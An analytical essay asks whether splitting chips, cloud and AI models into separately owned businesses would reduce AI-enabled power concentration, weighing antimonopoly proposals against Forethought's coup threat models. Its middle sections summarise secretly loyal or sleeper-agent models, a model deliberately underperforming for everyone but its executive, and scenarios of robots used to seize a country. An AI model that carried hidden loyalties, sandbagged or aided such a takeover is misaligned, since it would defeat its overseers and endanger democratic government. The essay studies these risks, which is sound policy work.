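# Would structural separation of the AI stack reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration?

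## The AI stack and what structural separation would split

Structural separation is a rule that bars one owner from controlling two or more layers of an industry. In artificial intelligence (AI), it would break up the handful of very large companies that now combine businesses such as chip design, cloud computing and AI model development. Its advocates want it mainly to strengthen competition. Another concern is that one of these companies, or a group allied with a government, could gain control of AI systems strong enough to overpower every rival, including a state, and use them to take political control illegitimately. Whether separation would make this less likely depends on what the layers are, who owns them and where the law would divide them.

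### From the chip factory to the user

OpenAI's ChatGPT depends on a long chain of suppliers, which the industry calls the AI stack and divides into layers. Upstream layers supply inputs to downstream layers, which are closer to the user. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, count four layers: hardware, cloud computing, models and applications. Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, add training data as a fifth. For the question of who could control AI, splitting hardware into chip manufacturing and chip design is more useful than adding data, because the companies that design AI chips mostly do not manufacture them. The layers are then chip manufacturing, chip design, cloud computing, models, and the channels that reach users.

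A factory, or foundry, prints a finished chip design onto silicon with lithography machines, which draw circuits with light. The foundry or a contractor then cuts, packages and tests the chips. According to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the newest chips require, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the manufacture of advanced chips. TSMC's leadership said in 2024 that 99 per cent of the world's AI chips use its technology. AI processors also need fast memory, and three makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, hold most of that market. An advanced factory repays its cost only at enormous scale, so most chip designers hire a foundry instead of building one.

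Nvidia leads the chip layer. Its graphics processing units (GPUs), first designed for video games, carry out thousands of calculations at once, as AI requires. The OECD cites estimates that put Nvidia's share of GPUs for AI above 80 per cent. CUDA, the software through which programmers use Nvidia's GPUs, has become the industry standard, and customers who leave Nvidia have to give it up. AMD is the most direct rival. Several of Nvidia's own customers also compete with it by designing custom AI chips, which they now develop alone or with a partner for their own use. Google has its tensor processing unit (TPU), Meta has its MTIA family, and Amazon and Microsoft have also developed chips, as Xataka's *Anthropic replica la jugada de OpenAI* recounts. In June 2026 OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models, and OpenAI described its business as stretching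 "from products to models and now to chips".

Chips become useful for AI only when thousands of them are wired together in a data centre with power and cooling. The resulting computing power, known as compute, is used for training, which builds a model from data, and inference, which runs the finished model for its users. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which the industry calls hyperscalers along with their parent companies, hold over 60 per cent of the world cloud market, according to the OECD. Oracle and specialists such as CoreWeave compete with them for AI work.

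The OECD separates public clouds, which in principle sell to anyone, from private clusters, which a company builds for its own business and may or may not rent out. A company can move from one category to the other within months. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company and the owner of the AI developer xAI, trains xAI's Grok models at its Colossus data centres in Memphis, but it now earns its AI revenue mainly by renting capacity to Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI (Khaleej Times, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, 2026). Rentals, Grok and a newly acquired software business have raised SpaceX's quarterly AI revenue to $7.6 billion, more than its Starlink satellite service brings in (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026).

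The model is the trained system. Frontier models are those among the most capable, and frontier developers are the companies that train them. OpenAI with GPT, Anthropic with Claude and Google with Gemini lead this layer in late 2026. Khaleej Times places Grok behind all three. People use these models through channels such as the ChatGPT app, Google's search page, Microsoft's office software or Cursor, a programming tool whose maker SpaceX bought in June 2026.

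### Who owns what in late 2026

Few of the leading companies operate in only one layer. The table shows where eight of them stood in chips, cloud and models as of October 2026. Much of it is based on TechTalks' *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure*, updated with news reports on changes since June.

| Company | AI chips | Cloud and data centres | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
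| Google | Designs TPUs; outside buyers include Anthropic | Google Cloud, a hyperscaler | Gemini, at the frontier |
| Amazon | Designs Trainium and Inferentia | Amazon Web Services, a hyperscaler | Own models; stake in Anthropic |
| Microsoft | Designs its own accelerators | Azure, a hyperscaler | Phi and MAI models, behind the frontier; stake in OpenAI |
| Meta | Designs MTIA | Own data centres | Muse Spark |
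| SpaceX (xAI) | Buys from Nvidia | Colossus 1 and 2, for its own use and for rent | Grok, behind the leaders |
| Nvidia | Market leader in GPUs | Stake in CoreWeave | Nemotron open models; stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño, with Broadcom, for its own use | Rents, from Oracle among others | GPT, at the frontier |
| Anthropic | Design team, no chip yet | Rents from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX; plans its own data centres | Claude, at the frontier |

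TechTalks calls Google the only company native to every layer. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also have an entry in all three columns, but Google stands out for the strength of its entries, with a frontier model, one of the three largest clouds and a chip that outsiders want. Anthropic plans to buy $36 billion worth of Google's chips, according to Reuters' *Anthropic in talks with chip startup MatX to speed up chip design*. Meta's data centres are also on a hyperscaler's scale. Heffernan's *SpaceX*, an investor's commentary that relays figures from the research group Epoch AI, puts the capacity already live at Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana at 1,632 megawatts, more than the 1.4 gigawatts that SpaceX reported for its whole AI fleet at the end of June.

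Companies in the AI stack have quickly expanded into other layers. When Narechania and Sitaraman used ChatGPT to illustrate the stack in 2024, almost every level had a different company: an OpenAI model ran on Microsoft's cloud, which used chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC made. Two years later OpenAI has its own chip, though its head of hardware told Tom's Hardware, in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*, that OpenAI's own demand would absorb the supply for a long time. Anthropic has hired chip engineers and discussed buying MatX, a chip start-up, for roughly $7 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing also revealed plans for its own data centres. Nvidia has expanded towards the user. It publishes open models, which anyone may download and which create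 demand for its chips, and it has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share such models, for $12.93 billion. NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

Commercial motives drive all of these moves. Developers want to escape Nvidia's prices and use chips suited to their models, while Nvidia wants to keep them using its hardware. Narechania and Sitaraman argued in 2024 that the basic organisation of the industry was stable enough to regulate without waiting. They were right about the order of the layers, but the companies in each layer have changed, so a law that named companies would become outdated much faster than one that named layers.

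### What counts as separation

Narechania and Sitaraman use a definition from public utility law, under which structural separations "limit the lines of business in which a firm can engage". The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, describes the same tool as a way to break up big companies so that they cannot own several stages of a supply chain. Under both descriptions, the tool targets vertical integration, where one firm controls successive layers through ownership or contract. It does not directly address horizontal concentration, where one or a few firms control most of a single layer.

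The strongest separation rule is divestiture, which requires the owner to sell or spin off one of the businesses, leaving two companies with different shareholders and boards. Amazon, for example, would have to give up Amazon Web Services, or keep it and sell its chip business.

A ban on lines of business forbids a company in one layer from entering another. It disrupts little where the company has not yet entered, and it prevents future expansion. For example, a ban that kept developers out of the cloud layer would stop Anthropic from building its own data centres. Any divestiture that lawmakers want to last also needs a ban, since a company that sold its model unit could otherwise hire researchers and start again.

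The weakest version of separation lets one owner keep both businesses but requires them to operate as separate units, each with its own managers and accounts, that trade with each other on the terms they offer outsiders. It resembles a nondiscrimination rule, under which an integrated firm must treat its own downstream business and that business's rivals alike. Narechania and Sitaraman regard nondiscrimination on its own as second best, because a regulator has to monitor prices and conduct or wait for complaints from firms that may fear their supplier. Under a separation rule, a firm commits a violation by taking part in the forbidden business at all, which a regulator can see from outside.

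Separate units under one owner fall further short of divestiture when the concern is power rather than price. An owner who appoints the heads of both units can direct both, however fair the terms of trade between them, so this arrangement does not meet the strict definition of separation, which rules out common control. Even after divestiture, an independent cloud company could still choose its customers and charge them different prices, so Narechania and Sitaraman would add equal-access rules to a split.

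### Three cuts

Chips, cloud and models can be separated in three places. Which companies each separation would affect depends on how the cloud and chip layers are defined. The cloud layer has to include data centres that a company keeps for its own use, because compute trains a model equally well whether or not its owner rents it out. A rule covering only public clouds would miss Meta, and would have missed SpaceX until it started renting out capacity. The chip layer likewise has to include chips that a company designs but does not sell, such as Jalapeño.

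Separating **chips from cloud** would take the TPU business away from Google Cloud, Trainium and Inferentia from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft's accelerators from Azure and MTIA from Meta's data centres. Google's chip business would at least start with an outside customer. Nvidia would keep its GPUs, and its investment in CoreWeave unless the rule covered minority stakes. SpaceX, which buys its chips, would lose nothing. OpenAI plans to install its Jalapeño chips with data centre partners, and it would lose nothing either as long as those partners own the sites.

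Separating **cloud from models** would affect Google most, because it would split Gemini from the data centres that train it. SpaceX would have to choose between Colossus and Grok, and Meta between its data centres and Muse. Amazon and Microsoft would give up their in-house models but could still host other developers' models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent their computing power, would stay intact, but Anthropic would have to drop its plan to own data centres. The separation would therefore also restrict independent developers that want to stop depending on a hyperscaler.

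Separating **chips from models** would affect two companies that the other cuts would not. OpenAI would lose its Jalapeño chip, and Nvidia would lose its Nemotron models. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would again have to split up, and Anthropic would have to disband its chip team.

Together the three cuts would split seven of the eight companies in the table and block the expansion plans of the eighth, Anthropic. They would not apply to ASML or TSMC, which are already separate from the cloud and model businesses, and they would let Google keep both Gemini and the search engine that brings Gemini its users. Unless lawmakers wrote them to cover shareholdings, the cuts would also leave in place the cloud companies' stakes in developers. Anthropic describes Google, Amazon and Microsoft in its filing as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan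 Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

### The proposals and their grounds

Narechania and Sitaraman, law professors at Berkeley and Vanderbilt, would separate the cloud from everything above it in the stack, including models and applications. A cloud company would then sell computing capacity to all kinds of users, much as a utility sells electricity, and would have no downstream business of its own to favour. Narechania and Sitaraman expect that cloud companies would have to compete by improving their clouds, and that developers could build what they liked without being pushed into one supplier's system. Separating chips from cloud would be optional. If regulators decide that the two work better together, they write, one company could own both but would still be separated from the layers above. As a by-product, the proposal would separate chips from models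 wherever a chip designer is also a cloud company, but Nvidia and OpenAI could keep both their chips and their models.

Separation is one part of a programme that also includes equal access, interoperability between clouds, public computing facilities and subsidies that favour new entrants. Its proponents want such rules in place before harm occurs because they expect lawsuits afterwards to work less well.

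Their reasons are mostly about competition. The chapter on the harms of an AI oligopoly has about nine pages on high prices, self-preferencing, copying, acquisitions and lock-in, and about six on national security, inequality and democracy combined. *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a shorter policy brief by Sitaraman and Narechania, gives the same reasons in the same order. A typical worry in the brief is that Microsoft, which has a financial stake in OpenAI, could favour OpenAI over other developers that need Microsoft's cloud.

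The security argument is about resilience. With so few suppliers, a war, pandemic or cyberattack that closed one foundry or one cloud could disable many services at once. The democratic argument is closer to power, but it describes influence within a working political system, where a few companies would shape what people read and spend their wealth on lobbying. Neither argument depends on a company being able to defeat a government.

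The AI Now Institute casts a wider net in the AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*, and its title states the ground on which it argues. It lists possible separations without choosing among them:

- Keep cloud companies out of the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build applications. This is the cut between cloud and models.
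- Make the big technology firms divest their cloud businesses from the rest of the company. Amazon's cloud would then leave its shops as well as its chips and models.
- Keep foundation-model companies out of other AI markets. Read broadly, this would cover chips, data centres and perhaps even the ChatGPT app.
- Bar chip designers from investing in AI developers. Nvidia, which backs both OpenAI and Anthropic, is the obvious target, but Google designs chips and owns part of Anthropic too.

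The institute would also stop technology companies from owning both energy companies and data centres. Its item on chip designers is unusual because it covers investments as well as ownership. A rule limited to outright ownership would leave much of what the table above shows unchanged. But the list of options is only a few sentences long, and the institute does not specify how large a stake would count or which separation matters most.

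### What the cuts would have to achieve

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. A market split equally among four firms scores 4 × 25² = 2,500. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives larger firms more weight, so if one of the four firms grew to 70 per cent and the others shrank to 10 per cent each, the index would rise to 5,200.

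The index measures concentration in one layer at a time, so a vertical cut does not change it directly. Suppose four identical companies each own a cloud and a model developer, and each holds a quarter of both markets. Both layers score 2,500. Separating the clouds from the developers turns the four companies into eight, but each layer still has four equal firms and still scores 2,500. The scores would fall only later, if new developers entered because cloud companies no longer had their own models to favour. Narechania and Sitaraman count on that effect, which may or may not happen.

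The HHI also depends on which market shares it uses. Economists usually calculate it from sales, which would leave out a chip like Jalapeño because OpenAI keeps it for its own use. Shares of compute would include it, and would be a better measure if the concern is concentrated capability rather than high prices.

Addressing that fear is a harder test than the one the proposals were written to meet. Decisive capability means an AI advantage large enough for its holder to overpower rivals, including a state. The holder could be a single company that owns every layer it needs, or a coalition of separately owned companies acting together or under government direction. The question is whether separating chips from cloud, cloud from models, or chips from models would stop either of them from gaining that capability.

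## Market power and decisive capability as two different harms

A company with market power can raise prices, worsen its terms or shut out rivals without losing its customers. It may or may not also have decisive capability. An investigator would look for different evidence of each, and a remedy that lowers prices could leave the balance of capability unchanged.

### What would count as evidence

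Market power appears in prices, margins and exclusion. Where competition is strong, a company that charges far more than its costs loses customers to a cheaper rival, so a high margin that lasts for years suggests that something keeps rivals out. A large market share is weaker evidence because, as Zingales (2017) points out in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, higher concentration does not necessarily mean more market power. He finds stronger evidence in the work of Simcha Barkai, who separated profit from the ordinary cost of capital and estimated that this profit grew from 2 per cent of US GDP in 1984 to 16 per cent in 2014.

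Exclusion leaves evidence in contracts and conduct. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission concluded in a leaked report that Google had signed agreements that stopped web publishers from showing competing search results, but the commissioners dropped the case.

By these standards, the market for AI models looked competitive in late 2024. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites observers who thought the leading developers' prices barely covered their variable costs, even though OpenAI was far ahead in users and revenue.

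Decisive capability has three signs of its own:

- A capability lead, meaning that one developer's best system, released or not, can do things that nobody else's can.
- Exclusive access, meaning that only a few people can use that system, or use it without restrictions.
- Control of force, meaning that military AI systems and robots follow the orders of one person or a small group.

A company could show all three without selling anything. An investigator would therefore learn little from sales records and much more from test results, usage logs and military command rules. Most of this evidence is inside companies and armies.

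### The argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar and published by the research organisation Forethought, explains how an AI advantage could become political control. The paper argues that coups almost never happen in mature democracies because they need soldiers, and soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Elsewhere, more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

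Forethought then assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and that can operate robots in place of soldiers. It says this is far beyond the AI of April 2025. It estimates that if such systems arrive by 2030 and run as efficiently as a human brain, a company could afford millions or even billions of copies. Someone plotting a coup could then replace the people whose cooperation coups have always needed. Forethought identifies three risk factors, and the number of firms affects each differently.

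One is an AI workforce loyal to a leader. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse an order, and AI systems trained to obey one person would remove that check. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state insists that combat robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The military is in a hurry and trains the robots to follow both the law and his orders without settling which comes first, so they will carry out some illegal commands.

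Having more suppliers would do little to prevent this. If five independent companies build the robots and all five accept the same chain of command, the head of state controls all five fleets. Competition could make matters worse if a supplier that insists on safeguards loses the contract to one that does not. Forethought instead proposes rules about command, such as requiring several senior officers to approve large operations.

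A chief executive could also order the company's internal AI systems to build a secret loyalty into the next model, which would pass it on to its successors until one of them was used in military equipment. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. Forethought concedes that this kind of deception is still basic and easy to detect, and that inserting it unnoticed into a prominent model would be very difficult. It expects such deception to become harder to detect and easier to insert once AI systems do most of the work of building new AI.

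The number of developers matters much more in this case. Rivals of similar ability can help auditors look for hidden loyalties, and a government can use one company's AI to monitor another's. When a single developer is far ahead, the only people with enough skill to check its models may be the people under suspicion. Separate ownership further downstream does not solve this, because companies that rely on one developer's model share a single point of failure. Forethought wants militaries to buy from several manufacturers, but warns that this will fail if the manufacturers all use AI from the same developer.

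The third risk factor, exclusive access to dangerous capabilities, does not depend on any government deploying military AI. A small group whose AI was far better than everyone else's could hack into other people's weapons, design and build its own in secret, or use superior political strategy to win elections and then dismantle the limits on its power. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to fall as training costs rise, AI begins to speed up AI research, and governments consolidate projects. It also expects fewer people inside each company to have access to these capabilities.

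Exclusive access depends heavily on how many developers have similar capabilities. Forethought argues that once AI is accelerating its own development, a delay of a few months could amount to an enormous gap. At that point, four rivals a year behind would be a weak check on the leader.

The risk factors also reinforce each other. An executive with exclusive access to the best AI could give models hidden loyalties that auditors with weaker AI would miss, and a secretly loyal model could deliberately perform badly for everyone except the executive.

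Forethought concludes that the risk of a coup is "significantly higher" if only one project is developing frontier AI, but still serious if there are several similarly capable companies. A sole project would have no peer to audit it and little commercial reason to share its best systems, and the government and military would depend on it for all their frontier AI. Having several companies would remove those problems, but a head of state could still demand obedient AI systems, and an executive could still misuse their own company's AI.

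This conclusion rests on reasoning and hypothetical scenarios, since nobody has yet attempted an AI-enabled coup. Forethought does not put a probability on either case. Its recommendations include "encouraging vertical disintegration" to spread decisions across companies, which in practice means structural separation or something close to it. But it calls a different measure particularly promising, namely contracts that give both companies and governments real bargaining power.

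### Two invented markets

Suppose five AI labs each make 20 per cent of sales. The HHI is 5 × 20² = 2,000. Prices are low and customers switch easily, so a competition authority has little reason to intervene. But one lab also has an unreleased model far more capable than anything the other four have built. It can find security flaws that nobody else can, and only a few executives can use it.

In another market, one firm makes every sale, so the HHI is 10,000, the highest possible score. Three other firms have equally capable models, but they use them internally or have not won customers. A competition authority would want to know why, because the seller may be blocking them. The seller's market power is uncertain, since the other three could enter if it raised prices and nothing stood in their way. Its chance of overpowering everyone else is small because their models are as capable as its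 own.

The HHI is therefore five times higher in the market where decisive capability is less of a danger. Calculating the index from shares of compute instead of sales would help. If the leading lab in the five-lab market used 60 per cent of the compute and each of the others 10 per cent, the index would be 60² + 4 × 10² = 4,000. But a compute-based index would still not reflect a lead that came from better algorithms.

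Separating cloud from models would not close the gap either. Even if each of the five labs owned a cloud and had to give it up, the secret model would stay with the lab that trained it. In the single-seller market, separation might help the other three firms win customers if the seller had been using its cloud to hold them back. That would benefit customers, but capability was already evenly balanced and would remain so.

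In real markets the two harms are more closely linked, because sales pay for the compute that builds better models, but they can still diverge quickly. According to Korinek and Vipra, in September 2023 OpenAI had both a significant technical lead with GPT-4 and the largest market share. By November 2024, 16 labs had surpassed the original GPT-4, and users comparing answers from OpenAI's best model and Google's preferred OpenAI's only about 55 per cent of the time. OpenAI still led in users and revenue. This resembles the single-seller market, where sales are concentrated but capability is spread out. However, the comparisons covered only publicly available models, so they could not have revealed a lab like the secret leader.

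### How market power becomes political power

Market power can also lead to control by a slower path. Zingales describes a "Medici vicious circle", named after the banking family that came to rule Florence, in which money is used to gain political power and that power is used to make more money. He argues that market power gives a firm more ability to influence politics and more reason to do so. Officials are more likely to believe an unspoken promise of a future job from a company that is sure to survive. A dominant company employs many of the specialists in its field, and it can shape opinion through advertising and research funding. It also has more to lose from a hostile government.

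His most extreme example is the East India Company, which received a 15-year monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600. When Parliament chartered a competitor, the company's shareholders bought enough of it to force a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million and kept its monopoly, which lasted until 1833 for tea. By 1764 it also in effect ruled Bengal.

Zingales's modern evidence suggests that large companies often get the rules they want on particular issues, but not that they choose governments. He cites Thomas Lambert's finding that regulators were 44.7 per cent less likely to begin enforcement action against banks that lobbied. He also notes that Google's employees visited the White House 427 times between Barack Obama's first inauguration and October 2015. He asks whether those visits helped the company when the Federal Trade Commission dropped its case, but does not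 show that they did. Zingales also observes that Donald Trump won in 2016 without the endorsement of any of the top 100 US corporations. His US figures end in the mid-2010s, before the current AI boom.

Zingales points out that even the largest modern corporations lack the power to wage war and the legal power to detain people. Forethought argues, in effect, that advanced AI could give a company the power to wage war.

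In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a gradual route that needs no army. She combines power grabs with economic forces and "epistemic interference", meaning damage to people's ability to understand what is happening and act together. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government would have less reason to look after its citizens. People might also come to depend on AI advisers that favour the companies behind them, while those companies used personalised persuasion on individual legislators. Wealth would buy influence over information, and confused voters would find it harder to resist the next transfer of wealth or power.

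In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines a United States that still holds elections. Political parties use biased AI systems to choose candidates, the candidates compete to offer the most generous state handouts, and a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. She believes AI would make money and power reinforce each other much faster than they do today. A billionaire who wants more workers has to find, persuade and organise them, but one with enough compute could run more copies of an AI system.

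Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI never advanced beyond its present level, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. In a forum post about the profile, *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, she wrote that she had found "surprisingly little analysis" of how epistemic interference would work in practice. There is much more historical precedent for the part of her account that concerns wealth.

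### How far a remedy for market power would reach

Korinek and Vipra write that preventing excessive concentration in AI could serve a "dual purpose", keeping the economy competitive and acting as a check on power. For structural separation to do both, it would have to produce more frontier developers or reduce each company's political influence.

More developers at the frontier would make exclusive access less likely and secret loyalties easier to catch. Separating cloud from models would help if it drew in new developers, as Narechania and Sitaraman expect. But the newcomers would have to match the leader's best internal system, and they might fall short of it even if their products were competitive. The frontier also became crowded by 2024 without structural separation. Elon Musk's xAI had one of the three highest-ranked models within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra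 take as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter.

Separation affects political influence more directly. Zingales argues that a company's influence depends on its overall size as well as its market share, so a town's main employer has political weight even if it sells in a competitive market. Separating Amazon's cloud business from its chip business could therefore reduce its influence even if the HHI did not change in either layer. The new companies might also lobby against each other, since the cloud company would want lower chip prices and the chip company would want higher ones. They could still lobby together where they agree, such as in opposing AI regulation.

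Structural separation would not constrain a head of state who has an obedient AI workforce, and it might weaken companies that could otherwise resist such a leader. Zingales wants firms and the state balanced so that neither can dominate the other. Hadshar warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for a government official to do so.

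A break-up that comes too late could also provoke the seizure of power it was meant to prevent. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI company automates its own research and builds a huge industrial base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break up the company because of its monopoly power, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of small drones and takes over the country. Hadshar's profile has a quieter version, in which a US president wants to block a merger that would give one company 60 per cent of the compute behind American AI. A government council, whose AI systems run on technology from one of the merging companies, supplies economic models that predict collapse if the merger is blocked, and the president's proposal fails.

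Both stories are fiction, but they illustrate a real difficulty in using competition law against decisive capability. Enforcers would have to act before the company was strong enough to resist, when their strongest evidence might concern only prices, margins and exclusion.

### The sceptical view

A sceptic could accept all of the evidence on market power and still regard the threat of a coup as speculation. Korinek and Vipra call the idea that AI will do any cognitive work a human can do "clearly speculative", although they think economists should prepare for it. They also describe a camp that expects very little from AI. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that generative AI would add only 0.07 per cent a year to growth over the next decade. If he is right, Korinek and Vipra write, concentration in the AI market would be "a footnote in economic history".

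That estimate undermines the case against market power too, because a monopoly over a minor technology would also be a minor problem. The view that ordinary market power is the real danger holds only if AI is commercially important but not overwhelming. Its commercial importance has become easier to defend. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the whole generative AI market in 2023, while SpaceX's AI business alone now brings in more than twice that in a quarter.

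Hadshar's profile includes several arguments against her own position. AI may never become much better than people at persuasion. Using AI to build better AI may produce only modest gains, so that rivals catch up. Voters, courts, the media and competing companies have reasons to defend the power they already have. People planning a coup might hesitate to rely on an AI system that could turn against them.

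The most important of these arguments concerns whether competitors can catch up. If automated research gives the leader only a short advantage, several developers will keep similar capabilities, and separation can be judged like any other competition remedy, by whether it brings lower prices and new entrants at an acceptable cost. If the advantage grows and lasts, low prices would not show who holds the strongest system. Public rankings cannot settle which case applies because they compare released models, and the dangerous lead would be in a model nobody outside the company had seen.

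## Independent suppliers as checks on a power grab

Even if AI replaces the soldiers who might refuse to join a coup, as Forethought fears, it still depends on chips, data centres and developers, and the people who run those businesses can also refuse. Each independent supplier whose refusal could stop the plan is a veto point. If three different companies owned the chips, the cloud and the model, a plotter would need all three to cooperate, whereas the chief executive of a company that owned all of them would need no outside cooperation in those layers. This is the strongest argument for separation as protection against a power grab, because it would hold even if a split never lowered prices or attracted new companies.

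### What a supplier could do

If the head of an AI developer planned to use its models to take over a government, a supplier could notice that something was wrong, refuse new orders, cut off what it already provides, or tell a regulator, a rival or a newspaper.

A cloud host is in the best position to do these things because it provides its service continuously. It knows how much computing power the customer uses, and when and where, and it can stop the service. But it may not know what the computing is for, because customers encrypt their data and privacy commitments often keep the host from looking at it. A developer that secretly moved half its compute to designing weapons might look to the host like one training its next model.

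A chip seller knows who ordered its chips and where they went, but learns little after that. Chips it has already delivered normally keep working, but it can refuse the next order, which matters in a long race. Forethought warns that a leading developer could turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one by buying more chips, and a seller could prevent that by refusing to sell. The seller could do little about a plot that took a few weeks on existing hardware, unless the chips depended on updates or licences it could withhold. That control would also be dangerous, because anyone who took over the seller could disable many customers' chips at once.

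A supplier can stop a power grab only if it sees enough to recognise the plan and has a reason to act. That reason is weaker if the customer provides much of the supplier's revenue or if the supplier owns shares in the customer. The supplier must also be legally free to withhold supply, but a contract may oblige it to continue and a government may be able to override its refusal. The customer must also be unable to replace the supplier quickly.

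Finally, the supplier has to act in time. Forethought points out that the crucial period for preventing secret loyalties in military AI may come long before a military buys anything, while the developer is still using the models internally. Once robots running on their own chips are in service, shutting down the data centre that trained them might achieve nothing.

### Counting the vetoes

Suppose an outside plotter needs chips, cloud computing and a model, and each owner independently agrees to help with probability 0.5. That figure is only illustrative, since nobody knows how likely a real supplier would be to help. If one firm owns all three layers, the plotter succeeds 50 per cent of the time. If each layer has a different owner, all three must agree, and the probability falls to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent.

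Now suppose that each layer has three interchangeable suppliers and the plotter needs only one of them. All three refuse with probability 0.5³ = 12.5 per cent, so the chance that at least one agrees is 87.5 per cent. The chance of finding a willing supplier in every layer is 0.875³, or about 67 per cent. Competition within each layer therefore weakens the check that separate layers provide.

The 50 per cent figure assumes that only one integrated firm exists, so it does not show that nine separate companies are more dangerous than integrated ones. If there were three integrated firms, the plotter could approach each in turn and would succeed 87.5 per cent of the time. Splitting those three firms into nine would reduce this to 67 per cent. With the number of suppliers in each layer fixed, a vertical split always makes an outside plotter's task harder. New entrants make it easier again, and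 Narechania and Sitaraman hope that separation will attract them.

The table gives the plotter's chance of success for three different levels of willingness.

| Arrangement | Each owner agrees 10% of the time | Each owner agrees 50% of the time | Each owner agrees 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One integrated firm | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Three integrated firms, any one of them enough | 27.1% | 87.5% | 99.9% |
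| Three layers, one owner each | 0.1% | 12.5% | 72.9% |
| Three layers, three suppliers each | 2.0% | 67.0% | 99.7% |

Whether nine separate suppliers are safer than one integrated firm depends heavily on how willing the suppliers are to help with a power grab. If each owner agrees 10 per cent of the time, the nine suppliers are five times safer. The two arrangements are equally safe at about 32 per cent, and above that the single firm is safer.

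Separation does most against an insider, especially when few suppliers remain. The head of an integrated firm needs no outside supplier of chips or cloud computing, although the firm's own staff might refuse to help. After a split, the head of the model company would need to get both from other companies. The chance of getting both is 25 per cent with one supplier in each layer and about 77 per cent with three in each.

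Suppliers of frontier computing may also be less interchangeable than the table assumes. If each supplier had a 50 per cent chance of being willing, and the plotter needed two of the three in every layer because no single company had enough spare capacity, the plotter's chance of securing every layer would fall from 67 per cent back to 12.5 per cent.

Disclosure has a similar effect. A plotter who can approach suppliers quietly can keep asking until one agrees. If every supplier that refused also exposed the plan, the plot would succeed only if the first supplier approached in each layer agreed. The chance of that would again be 12.5 per cent, however many competitors there were. But a supplier can expose a plan only if it knows what the customer intends, which an order for ordinary cloud capacity does not reveal.

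These figures assume that suppliers decide independently. In practice they follow the same news, face the same laws and often depend on the same government. Suppose that half the time all the suppliers make the same decision, with agreement and refusal equally likely, and half the time they decide independently. The plotter's chance of success rises from 12.5 to about 31 per cent with one owner in each layer, and falls from 67 to about 58 per cent with three. If the suppliers always made the same decision, both chances would be 50 per cent, and the split would add no protection against an outside plotter. If they all obeyed a government order to cooperate, the plotter would succeed every time.

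### Rivals who can fight back

A company with its own model comparable to the plotter's can help the other side as well as refuse to help the plotter. It could find and repair the security flaws the plotter meant to exploit, or give the government an AI system able to match the plotter's. Forethought argues that if everyone had access to the same dangerous capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country because others could keep it in check.

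This benefit is separate from the veto, because the rival does not have to supply the plotter or learn about the plan in advance. Competition weakens the veto but strengthens this benefit, since a third frontier developer gives an outside plotter another company to approach and the defenders another possible ally.

Splitting the layers of the AI stack does not by itself create rivals that could check a power grab, and it could make the existing ones more dependent on their suppliers, which can refuse to serve defenders as well as plotters. If a law separated Gemini from Google's data centres, the company that owned Gemini could resist a plotter only while some cloud company was willing to host it, and the cloud company would have no frontier model of its own.

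### Three refusals

No supplier has yet had to decide whether to help with an AI-enabled coup. The closest evidence comes from technology companies that restricted or cut off customers for other reasons.

In January 2021, days after supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol, Amazon Web Services suspended Parler, a social network popular with the American right. Amazon said that Parler was not removing posts that encouraged violence. Parler went offline and sued, but a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler returned about a month later with another host.

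Amazon met most of the conditions for an effective refusal. It could read Parler's posts, it had a reason to act, and the court did not stop it. But Parler could easily replace it, because a social network of that size needs only a modest amount of ordinary computing. A frontier developer would find it much harder to replace a host that supplied hundreds of megawatts. Apple and Google removed Parler's app from their stores in the same few days, so correlation between suppliers' decisions can also favour refusal.

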